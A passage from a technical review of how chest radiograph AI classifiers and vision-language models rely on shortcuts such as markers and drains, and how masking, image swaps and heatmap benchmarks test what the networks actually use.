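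The AUC for distinguishing any two collections was between 0.928 and 0.999. The COVID-19 repository was hardest to distinguish from the NIH images (0.928) and easiest to distinguish from the children's images (0.993). Results were similar with smaller squares, including when the researchers also evened out the contrast and cropped the images to similar proportions. For comparison, they cite an AUC of 0.76 for an earlier network that detected pneumonia on NIH images with the lungs visible. Most published COVID-19 studies had taken their positive images from the COVID-19 repository, so a network could have obtained similar results without using the lungs.

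Training on altered images shows only what information is available, as with the networks that recognised race from one ninth of a radiograph. DeGrave's marker swap is more direct evidence of what a COVID-19 network used.

To find a fairer test, Maguolo and Nanni also trained the network on COVID-19 images and two of the negative collections, again with the centre blacked out, and used the third negative collection for testing. With the lungs hidden, a fair test should give an AUC close to 0.5. The AUC was 0.68 with the NIH images held out, 0.62 with the Stanford images, and 0.36 or 0.42 with the children's images, depending on how they divided the COVID-19 images. They attribute the values below 0.5 to the network having learned what the negative collections it was trained on look like, which the children's images resembled even less than the COVID-19 images did. So an AUC near or below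 chance on new data doesn't mean that a network has stopped using the source of the images.

Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, made the opposite edit, keeping only the lungs. They assembled 2,678 radiographs from eight sources, outlined the lungs with a separate network, removed everything outside the outline and trained new classifiers on what was left. They measured performance by the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of diseased patients found with the share of positive predictions that are right.

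| Task | Full image | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise COVID-19 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Recognise other pneumonia | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Recognise the source of the image | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The researchers suspect that the full-image networks used annotations such as "AP Portable", which would fit the larger drop for COVID-19. The edit may also have removed real evidence, because their lung outlines left out the region where the lung overlaps the heart. Removing the background did not remove the shortcut, since an image's source could still be identified from the lungs with a score of 0.78, or 0.91 for the collection that supplied most of the normal images.

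Teixeira and colleagues also averaged LIME and Grad-CAM maps over the test images. The maps for the full-image networks often highlighted the upper corners, where annotations usually appear, while the maps for the lung-only networks highlighted the lungs. They take this as a sign that the lung-only networks are more reliable. But a network that receives only lungs has almost nowhere else to draw evidence from, so its maps would highlight the lungs even if it recognised nothing except the source. *Deep Learning Models for COVID-19 Chest X-ray Classification* also gives a reason to doubt masking as a remedy. It describes a training method that penalises features which reveal the source, and this method generalised better than masking the area outside the lungs.

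In *Mask of truth* (2024), Sourget and colleagues trained and evaluated networks on radiographs masked in different ways, including some with the lungs removed and some with only the lungs left. They did this for five chest findings, and also for glaucoma in photographs of the eye, where they masked the optic disc. They also enlarged the masks in steps until the masks covered the whole image.

Enlarging the mask helps to locate the evidence a network still uses when the lungs are hidden. A tight mask leaves visible the outline of the lungs and the tissue around them, where some signs of disease appear. If performance drops sharply once the mask covers that margin, the network probably depended on it. The network is more likely to be using a marker or some other cue far from the lungs if performance holds until only the corners remain. One of the five findings, an enlarged heart, can be valid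 to detect without the lungs, because the heart lies between them.

### Covering the labels

Researchers can also remove only the suspected shortcut. Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and his collaborators did this with radiograph labels, which show left or right or identify the person who took the film, according to Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*. Using 40,561 radiographs of arms, wrists and hands, the team trained three networks to separate normal from abnormal images. One received the original images, another received images with a black box over each label, and the third received only the labels. A radiologist then inspected heatmaps for 500 test images.

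The AUC was 0.844 with the original images, 0.857 with the labels covered and 0.638 with the labels alone. The heatmaps highlighted the labels in 89% of cases with the original images, and anatomy in 91% of cases with the labels covered.

The team takes this as support for covering labels. The heatmaps probably exaggerated the problem, though. Labels alone gave an AUC of 0.638, so the network that reached 0.844 must have drawn much of its information from the bones, even though nearly nine in ten of its maps emphasised the labels. Performance did not fall when the labels were covered, so a network can do without them, but finding out how much the first network had used them would require testing it on covered images.

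### Questions answered without the image

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and reply in text. Such a model may also answer correctly from the wording of the question, without using the radiograph.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested five such models. For comparison, they also tested two language models that received only the question, and a classifier built on the image network RAD-DINO that received only the image. The test had 2,548 yes-or-no questions about radiographs from the Boston collection. Most asked whether a named finding was present, and 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the image.

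The researchers kept each question fixed and changed the image. In a same-label swap, they replaced the radiograph with another patient's that had the same answer for the finding being asked about. In an opposite-label swap, they used one with the opposite answer. They also covered parts of the radiograph, removed it, or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat.

The table gives percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a system that always gives the same answer gets 50. The researchers calculated it on the 1,976 questions that require the image. The last two columns show what share of the correct answers changed after each swap.

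| System | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, image required | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 63.4 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 61.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 57.4 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 48.9 | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (question only) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 0 | 0 |
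| DeepSeek-R1-7B (question only) | 40.7 | 43.3 | 0 | 0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 72.2 | 66.0 | 17.7 | 59.5 |

The image-only classifier could not process the sentence questions, so its figures cover only the questions about findings.

On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, MedGemma-27B-text, a language model given no image, outscored two models that had one. It was right 91.8% of the time, and it beat Gemma-4-26B by 4.5 points on the questions both answered. It scored this high because it answered yes to nearly everything, and a system that always answered yes would have scored 100%. LLaVA-Med-7B, which was built for medical images, answered yes whatever radiograph it received.

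The two swaps together measure whether answers follow the image. After an opposite-label swap, a changed answer is right for the new patient. After a same-label swap, a changed answer is wrong. Each question has one replacement radiograph of each kind, so

share changed (opposite label) − share changed (same label) = sensitivity + specificity − 1

where the right-hand side refers to the replacement radiographs. A system that ignores the image gets 0, whichever answer it prefers. Mistral-Small-4-119B got 1.4 points, which is indistinguishable from 0. Its answers did change, but about as often when the label stayed the same. The three better vision-language models got 23 to 31 points and the image-only classifier got 42.

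Even for those three models, about half of the correct answers stayed the same when the opposite answer was correct for the new radiograph. A correct answer from one of them is therefore weak evidence that it recognised the finding in that patient. How often the answers changed also depended on the finding. The three models and the image-only classifier changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus), but three of the four changed less than 6% for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

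A system whose answers follow the label may still rely on a shortcut. If an image without a pneumothorax is replaced by one with a pneumothorax, the new image will often show a chest drain too. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement can differ from the original in devices, other findings and view. When they kept only the questions where both replacements had the same view as the original, the difference between the swaps fell to between 16 and 34 points for the same four systems.

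Removing the image is a less informative test. Given noise or the cat, the three models answered no whenever they answered a question about a finding, so their accuracy depended only on how many of the correct answers were no. This makes an earlier experiment that Lotfinia and colleagues cite harder to interpret. In that experiment, blank images lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o on Italian medical questions by 27.9% and that of three other models by 2.4% to 8.5%. The small drops may mean that those three models made little use of the images, but it could also be that their default answers happened to be correct.

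On 200 of the questions, half with the finding present and half with it absent, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored 50% to 73%. On another 80 cases, where the finding was always present, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% and three radiologists scored 59% to 81%. A model that ignores the radiograph would outscore the radiologists on a benchmark where the finding is always present.

### When the edited image is unlike any training image

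A network that has never processed a radiograph with a black rectangle may behave oddly when it receives one. Its score could change because the image is unfamiliar, even if the rectangle covers nothing important. Control edits are the usual answer to this objection. Lotfinia and colleagues covered the region that a radiologist had marked as the evidence for a finding, then covered a region of the same size elsewhere. One control lay in the far corner of the image. The other usually lay at the mirrored position on the opposite side of the chest. These percentages of correct answers changed:

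| System | Marked region | Far corner | Matched position |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 13.5 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

Hiding the marked region had a larger effect than hiding either control region in all four systems, so the unfamiliar look of an altered image can't be the whole explanation. It could, however, account for most of the effect in Qwen3-VL-32B. The choice of control also makes a large difference. A rectangle in the corner hides little anatomy, so it may disturb the model too little. A rectangle on the opposite lung matches the marked region more closely, but it hides real evidence when the disease affects both lungs.

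DeGrave's random patches have a similar weakness. They are the same size as the marker, but most contain no bright letter with sharp edges. A marker in a style found in neither group of images would have been a stricter control.

An edit can also have too little effect, so a low percentage of changed answers doesn't prove bad reasoning. The RAD-DINO classifier was the most accurate system on the questions about findings and followed the label most closely, yet covering the marked rectangle changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. It may use shortcuts elsewhere in the image or signs of disease outside the rectangle. Two radiologists each rated 120 of the markings and judged that only 58 and 47, respectively, covered the main location of the finding. When two radiologists read the covered images, 38% of one's correct answers and 13% of the other's changed, although the researchers had asked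 them to judge from whatever remained visible.

Counting changed answers also misses smaller effects. Removing the marker from DeGrave's positive image lowered the log odds by more than five points, but the answer remained positive, so this method would have recorded no change. The same problem affects the finding that the models were less confident in the answers that changed when the region was covered. Lotfinia and colleagues correctly conclude that high confidence doesn't indicate reliance on the marked region, but answers close to the threshold are also easier to flip, so some of the difference in confidence would appear in any system.

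Swapping whole radiographs avoids showing the network unfamiliar kinds of images, because every replacement is a real film, but the replacement shows a different patient. Training a new network on covered images also avoids this problem, but the result then describes the new network rather than the original. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest generating radiographs that remove the finding and preserve everything else. For pneumothorax, a test would ideally use two versions of the same film, one with the air removed and one with the drain removed. This is difficult when the disease and the markers vary together in the generator's training images. DeGrave's generators were trained on such images, and they changed both.

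## Heatmaps compared with radiologists' markings and with correct diagnoses

Comparing a heatmap with a region a radiologist has outlined is simpler than editing radiographs, because it needs only the original images. The comparison measures localisation, the second step in the argument from heatmaps. Researchers have also compared heatmaps with the correct diagnosis to find out whether an oddly placed heatmap is a sign that the prediction is wrong.

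### Radiologists as the benchmark

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings in Stanford radiographs. Two radiologists outlined each finding as a reference. A separate group outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, so the study also measures how well radiologists agree with one another.

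The researchers used two measures. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the heatmap's highest point, or the radiologist's chosen point, falls inside the reference outline. The overlap compares whole regions:

overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one outline

Software turned each heatmap into an outline by choosing a brightness threshold. The two measures, overlap with the reference and whether the heatmap's highest point falls inside it, can give different results. In one example of fluid around the lung, the overlap was only 0.078, but the highest point was inside the reference.

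The seven methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, occlusion, Eigen-CAM and DeepLIFT. Eigen-CAM highlights the dominant pattern in the feature maps regardless of the finding, and DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a reference image. Grad-CAM, applied to the combined output of 30 DenseNet-121 networks, generally did best. Its heatmaps had an average hit rate of 0.575 across the ten findings, compared with 0.814 for the radiologists. This comparison included only cases in which the networks had detected the finding, so missed diagnoses did not lower the heatmaps' hit rate.

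Grad-CAM's hit rate was significantly lower than the radiologists' for seven findings and not significantly different for the other three. Its overlap was worse for five findings but better for atelectasis and consolidation. The better overlap may reflect disagreement among radiologists more than good heatmaps, at least for consolidation, where the radiologists' own hit rate was only 0.51. Consolidation often has no sharp border, and people draw it differently.

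The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's hit rate was 66% lower and its overlap 76% lower. Grad-CAM localised small, elongated or irregular findings worst. Saporta and colleagues suspect that the heatmaps' coarse grid is the cause. In their preprint, they also attribute poor localisation to findings that occur in several places at once, but the abstract of the journal version, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), mentions only size and shape.

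The result for support devices is the most relevant to chest drains. The networks detected devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's highest point lay on the device in only 36% of cases. Because Grad-CAM often misses tubes and wires even in networks trained to detect them, a pneumothorax heatmap with no colour on the drain is weak evidence that the network did not use the drain.

The heatmaps may also have been right, and the networks may have detected devices indirectly, for instance from signs that a film came from a portable machine. Saporta and colleagues note more generally that poor localisation can mean that the network uses the wrong evidence and the heatmap correctly shows it, that the network uses the right evidence and the heatmap is wrong, or that both are at fault. They call the second case a nightmare, because developers would reject a sound network. Comparing heatmaps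 with radiologists' outlines cannot distinguish the three cases.

They also found that heatmaps overlapped the reference more when the network was more confident, and suggested that heatmaps may be safer to use alongside confident positive predictions. The correlation was modest (0.285 across all findings), and the calculation included false positives, which have zero overlap because there is no disease to outline. Part of the correlation may therefore exist only because confident predictions are more often right.

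### One fixed picture for every patient

Disease tends to occur in certain parts of the chest, so even a heatmap that is the same for every patient will overlap some of it. As a baseline, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, averaged all the radiologists' markings in the training and validation images and used the result as the heatmap for every test patient.

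They compared it with eight heatmap methods on 1,068 test images for pneumothorax and 1,486 for pneumonia. They treated each pixel's value as a prediction that the pixel shows disease, and scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. The figures below are for InceptionV3, a convolutional network.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
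| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed average picture | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to localise the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI divides the image into regions and ranks them by how much they contribute to the prediction. It was the only method that did significantly better than the fixed picture. Grad-CAM performed no differently from the fixed picture on pneumothorax and worse on pneumonia. Hit rates need a similar baseline. For example, an enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place, so a fixed dot near the middle of the chest would probably score well.

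Arun and colleagues recommend that developers who want to locate a finding train a network to locate it. This is good advice, but the outline from such a network does not show which parts of the image a separate diagnostic network used.

### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

Localisation also doesn't establish that a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They made a heatmap from a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and made the heatmap again for the same image. If the two heatmaps are much the same, the method cannot be showing what the trained network learned, because a network with random weights has learned nothing. They randomised the weights either one layer at a time, keeping the others fixed, or cumulatively across layers. In a second test,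 they retrained the network on shuffled labels.

Arun and colleagues applied the cumulative version to InceptionV3, starting at the layer closest to the score. They compared heatmaps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. For a threshold, they averaged the similarity of 50 random pairs of heatmaps from the trained network, each pair from two different radiographs. A method passed if randomising the whole network made its heatmaps less similar to the originals than this average.

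Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test on both datasets. The other five methods failed on pneumothorax, and two of them also failed on pneumonia, including XRAI, which had localised best. One likely reason is that XRAI takes its regions from the image itself, so the outlines of lungs and ribs can shape the heatmap whatever the network's weights are. For SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients, heatmaps from the randomised network localised pneumonia better than heatmaps from the trained network.

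The result for guided backpropagation conflicts with earlier work. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do not depend on the network's weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, the outcome of the test depended on the images, and guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label.

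Arun's pass mark may also be lenient. Chest radiographs all have the same layout, so heatmaps for two patients can look alike even when a method works well. This raises the average similarity between patients and makes the mark easier to meet.

Chapagai and colleagues ran a shorter version of the test on their two networks, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer called ViT-B/16. They randomised the last layer, then also the last block of layers, and compared the resulting Grad-CAM maps for 200 NIH radiographs with those from the trained networks. The rank correlation averaged between −0.13 and 0.15, so both networks passed. The DenseNet was almost certain to pass, because its class activation map depends directly on the weights of the last layer.

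Passing the weight-randomisation test shows that a heatmap depends on the network's weights, which is a minimum requirement. In the earlier drain example, randomising the weights would change both networks' maps, so Grad-CAM would pass the test on both, even though its maps would not distinguish the two networks.

Arun and colleagues also compared heatmaps from two InceptionV3 networks trained separately on the same task. On pneumothorax, the average similarity ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI. Two networks trained to outline the pneumothorax reached 0.98. When they compared InceptionV3 with a DenseNet-121, XRAI was again the most consistent method, at 0.49.

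They treat this consistency as desirable, but two networks with similar accuracy may have learned different features, in which case faithful heatmaps should differ. XRAI's consistency may also follow from its failure on the randomisation test, because a method that depends little on the weights will give similar heatmaps for any two networks.

### Scoring each patch separately

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, changed the network instead of the heatmap method. Their network cuts a radiograph of 512 × 512 pixels into 64 square patches, and the same small classifier scores each patch without access to the others. The raw score for the whole image is the average of the patch scores:

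z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₆₄)/64

The patch scores form the heatmap. Each score depends only on the pixels in its own patch, so a laterality marker in the corner cannot add colour to the lung. This is not true of the cells in a class activation map, which can depend on pixels elsewhere in the image.

The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. The AUC averaged 0.907 over the ten findings with outlines, compared with 0.908 for EfficientNetV2-S, an ordinary network of the same type that processes the whole image. Over all 14 Stanford labels, the average was 0.902 compared with 0.911, and the drop was clearest for pneumonia.

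Wienholt and colleagues used the radiologists' outlines from Saporta's study to compare the patch scores with Grad-CAM maps from the ordinary network. The table gives hit rates for six of the ten findings and the average across all ten.

| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | Patch scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.972 | 0.376 | 0.269 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.718 | 0.308 | 0.372 |
| Consolidation | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.482 |
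| Lung lesion | 0.850 | 0.216 | 0.564 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 0.195 | 0.794 |
| Support devices | 0.933 | 0.272 | 0.668 |
| Average of ten findings | 0.814 | 0.376 | 0.485 |

The patch scores did better than Grad-CAM on only four of the ten findings, but by large margins on lesions, pneumothorax and devices. The margins for lesions and pneumothorax are uncertain because the test images include few of either. A second version of the map, which multiplies the patch scores by the predicted probability, did better than Grad-CAM on nine findings and averaged 0.471. Grad-CAM++ had the highest overlap in correctly detected cases (0.238, against 0.168 for the better patch version).

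The comparison with Grad-CAM also depends on the network. Grad-CAM averaged 0.376 here but 0.575 in Saporta's study, on the same collection of outlined images. Saporta's figure came from 30 combined networks of a different design and counted only correctly detected cases. This comparison therefore shows only that MedicalPatchNet localises better than Grad-CAM applied to one particular network.

Wienholt and colleagues themselves argue that a higher hit rate does not make an explanation better. They imagine a network that detects fractures only from laterality markers, because every image with a fracture has an "R" and every other image has an "L". One heatmap method always highlights the marker, and another highlights random bones. The first method is completely faithful to the network but has a hit rate of zero, while the second gets a higher hit rate because it sometimes highlights a fracture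 by chance. Radiologists judging by eye would probably prefer the second method too.

An enlarged heart is a less extreme case. Radiologists outline the whole heart, while a network may need only its left and right edges to estimate its width. The outline and the heatmap would then differ, although both are reasonable.

In one published example, the networks wrongly reported a pneumothorax. All four heatmap methods in the figure highlight the patient's chest tube, and the patch scores trace its course most clearly. This is better evidence of a shortcut than a heatmap from a patient with a pneumothorax, because there should be no leaked air here to explain the highlighting. MedicalPatchNet's evidence for a pneumothorax must also come from inside the highlighted patches. This is only one example, though, and erasing the tube from the image would be a stronger test.

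When a patient has both air and a drain, the patch scores do little to show which one the network used. If the radiograph covers 35 cm of the patient, each patch is 4.4 cm wide, which is enough to contain both. The researchers acknowledge that a patch score doesn't identify the feature behind it, and that a cue present everywhere, such as one manufacturer's image processing, would raise all the patch scores about equally and give an even map.

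### Heatmaps as a warning of errors

A hospital can't check the localisation of each new heatmap, because it doesn't have an outline for each new patient. But a doctor might still distrust a prediction when the colour lies in an odd place. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether judging predictions this way would detect errors. Each of their two networks made 303,768 decisions on the test images from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi, with up to 12 findings per image.

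They first confirmed that the heatmaps localised poorly. On 520 findings in the Stanford images that radiologists had also marked, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for the DenseNet and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists. The DenseNet's hit rate was 0.964 for enlarged hearts in the NIH images but 0.053 for pleural thickening in the Hanoi images. The highest point of the transformer's heatmap never fell inside the radiologist's box for pneumothorax in the NIH images.

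To measure how plausible a heatmap is without knowing where the disease lies, they used anatomical enrichment. Software outlined the lungs and heart in each radiograph and drew a slightly enlarged region R around them. Enrichment is then

E = (share of the heatmap's total colour inside R) / (share of the image area inside R)

If the chest region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the colour, E is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A heatmap spread evenly over the image has an E of 1, and one concentrated on the corners has an E below 1. Dividing by the area matters because hospitals frame the chest differently, and a heatmap would otherwise seem more plausible just because the chest filled more of the image.

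The main analysis covered flags, the cases in which a network reported a finding. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the network and hospital. The researchers compared how well enrichment and the network's confidence distinguished correct flags from wrong ones. They measured confidence as the distance of the network's score from the threshold for reporting the finding. For each measure, they calculated an AUC for error detection, the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one.

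| Hospital | Network | Enrichment | Confidence | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | DenseNet | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| NIH | Transformer | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.000 |
| Stanford | DenseNet | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Stanford | Transformer | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | DenseNet | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| Hanoi | Transformer | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was close to chance in five of the six rows. Confidence was better in all of them, but it was still only a modest guide.

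For the last column, the researchers built an error detector from the network's confidence and how closely its scores for a radiograph matched those for the mirror image. They fitted one version with enrichment and one without on half of the NIH test patients, then applied both to the remaining patients and the other hospitals. This imitates a hospital buying a system whose warning was set up elsewhere. The confidence intervals exclude a gain from enrichment above 0.011 for either network at any site.

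In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment slightly raised the share of wrong flags, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

### Why a wrong prediction can have a plausible heatmap

When a network gives a high score, the class activation map always shows colour somewhere, even if the prediction is wrong. Disease and the structures a network could mistake for it are both mostly in the chest, so the colour usually falls there whether the prediction is right or wrong. Fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's flags had an enrichment below 1, and the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags.

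Suppose a patient's lung has fully re-expanded but the drain is still in place. A network that relies on drains wrongly predicts a pneumothorax, and the heatmap highlights the space beside the lung, where leaked air would be. The prediction therefore has high enrichment even though it is wrong.

Among the findings that the DenseNet did not report, high enrichment was even a sign of error, because heatmaps were more concentrated in cases it had missed than in cases it had correctly left unreported. Chapagai and colleagues interpret the missed cases as near misses, in which the evidence was in the right region but too weak to reach the threshold. The distance from the threshold already identifies such cases, so adding enrichment to the NIH detector again gained almost nothing (0.008 at most). Refitting the detector with labels from the new hospital did help with missed findings, by up to 0.052.

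### A relation that reversed between hospitals

For the DenseNet's flags, the relationship between enrichment and correctness also reversed between the NIH and Hanoi. At the NIH, after accounting for confidence, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat high enrichment as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with high enrichment were more often right. The NIH detector therefore adjusted for enrichment in the wrong direction there, which explains the drop of 0.023. The relationship also reversed with LIME and SHAP heatmaps, so Grad-CAM is probably not the cause.

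The mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. Typical enrichment differs between findings. At the NIH, the median was 1.94 for flags of an enlarged heart and 1.44 for flags of infiltration, a vague term for hazy areas in the lung. A flag's enrichment can therefore indicate which finding was flagged, and how often flags for each finding are wrong varies between hospitals.

In an invented example, two hospitals each have 100 flags for an enlarged heart, all with an enrichment (E) of 1.9, and 100 for infiltration, all with E = 1.4. Enrichment is useless for judging flags for either finding alone, because they all have the same value.

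| | Correct heart flags | Correct infiltration flags | AUC of enrichment, all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.45 |
| Second hospital | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 |

The heatmaps are the same at both hospitals, but high enrichment suggests an error at the first and a correct flag at the second. Something similar probably happened in Hanoi. The DenseNet flagged infiltration in 195 images, but only 58 images in the whole Hanoi test set showed it. At least 70% of those flags were therefore wrong, and they had low enrichment.

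The results for separate findings support this explanation. Across findings with enough flags, the median AUC of enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, both near chance. When the researchers refitted the detector on Hanoi labels, enrichment had a positive weight, but the detector still did not detect wrong flags significantly better.

### Why thresholds failed while ranking held

Some of the new errors at Stanford arose because the thresholds chosen at the NIH no longer suited the models' scores. The DenseNet's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, or one detected case out of 121, although its AUC was still 0.83. The transformer detected none.

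This can happen because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two patients with oedema have raw scores of 1.5 and 0.8, two without it have −0.5 and −1, and the threshold is 0.5. The network classifies all four correctly. If equipment or positioning at another hospital lowers every score by 2, the order stays the same and the AUC is still 1. But no score reaches the threshold, so the network misses both patients with oedema. Scores can also shift upwards. The transformer's sensitivity for atelectasis rose from 0.495 at the NIH to 0.700 at Stanford.

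This problem is hard to notice from heatmaps, because rescaling them removes information about how strong the evidence is. Chapagai and colleagues recommend choosing new thresholds on a sample of labelled local images before using a network at a new hospital.

### What enrichment leaves untested

The study summarised each heatmap only by its enrichment, which measures whether the colour lies in the chest. A radiologist would also ask whether it lies on something that resembles the reported disease. A heatmap for a falsely reported pneumothorax, with its colour over the heart, would have high enrichment but look wrong to a doctor. Doctors did not examine the heatmaps, so the results rule out a useful automatic check of this type but not every benefit to a human reader. The researchers also did not test whether disagreement between heatmap methods could serve as a warning sign, although LIME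 often disagreed with the other two methods on the DenseNet.

Errors in the NIH labels are another weakness. Some flags counted as false positives were probably real findings that the labels had missed, and such errors make any warning sign seem less accurate. They can't explain the whole result, because panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images, and enrichment was still no better than chance at Stanford. Some of the Stanford figures rest on few cases, with only 16 images showing a pneumothorax. The researchers also added the analysis of separate findings after their planned tests.

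Two other studies that Chapagai and colleagues cite reached compatible conclusions. Zain and colleagues, who used only the Hanoi images, concluded that overlap between a heatmap and a radiologist's box should not count as evidence that a diagnosis is correct. Mamun and colleagues found that when they moved networks to new hospitals, the share of a heatmap inside the lungs changed little, while the predicted probabilities became less accurate. Chapagai's heatmaps changed more. At Stanford, the DenseNet's enrichment fell for five of the six findings with enough flags to compare. The transformer's enrichment rose overall at Stanford, but in Hanoi it fell for four findings and rose for two. A hospital could use such shifts to notice that its images differ from the training images, but the direction of a shift did not indicate whether predictions had become less reliable.

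## Networks trained with planted shortcuts or constrained attention

Judging whether a heatmap is faithful requires knowing what the network used, and with ordinary hospital images nobody knows this for certain. Researchers can get around this by planting a shortcut, such as a tag added to the training images of one class. They then train a network and check whether the heatmap shows the tag. Test images from the same collection often contain the same spurious correlation, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), so an ordinary test score would not reveal that the network relies on the tag.

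A network may ignore a planted tag, so the researcher first has to confirm that the network uses it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, took untagged images that a network did not assign to the tagged class, added the tag, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class:

score = P(tagged class predicted with the tag | another class predicted without it)

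They counted a network as relying on the tag if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every planted signal.

### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand radiographs, to assess arthritis in knee radiographs and to recognise dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the images. Among the hand radiographs, only those of children before puberty had the tag.

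They then compared heatmaps by structural similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the averages for the tag in hand radiographs:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, tagged image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
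| Normal network, tagged image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row is encouraging for someone who already suspects the tag and checks a tagged image. The second row is somewhat less encouraging, because the heatmaps also resembled the tag when the network ignored it. A user with only one network could easily mistake that resemblance for evidence of a shortcut.

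The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and inspects only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this user. The guided backpropagation results support this directly, because the two networks' maps were nearly the same. The other three methods produced different maps for the two networks, but Arun and colleagues found that maps from two networks trained separately on the same task can differ about as much. The user also has no normal network to compare with.

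*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a response to this study, measures how well explanations from shortcut networks can be told apart from those of clean networks. The explanations often contained substantial information about the shortcut, but in a form people often could not perceive, so the two studies partly agree.

A network's use of the blurred background was harder to detect, and none of the four heatmap methods reliably indicated it, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

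They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment. Some were warned about possible shortcuts. Without any explanation, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a shortcut was 4. SmoothGrad heatmaps lowered it to 3, with or without the warning, so participants typically doubted the classifier but did not reject it.

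Only participants who received the warning and used TCAV rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2. TCAV uses example images collected by the user to measure how much a prediction depends on a concept, such as a tag, so it works only for concepts someone thought to test. The participants were not radiologists and were judging dog photographs, so their ratings are only indirect evidence about hospitals.

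### A tag, bright lines and an obstruction

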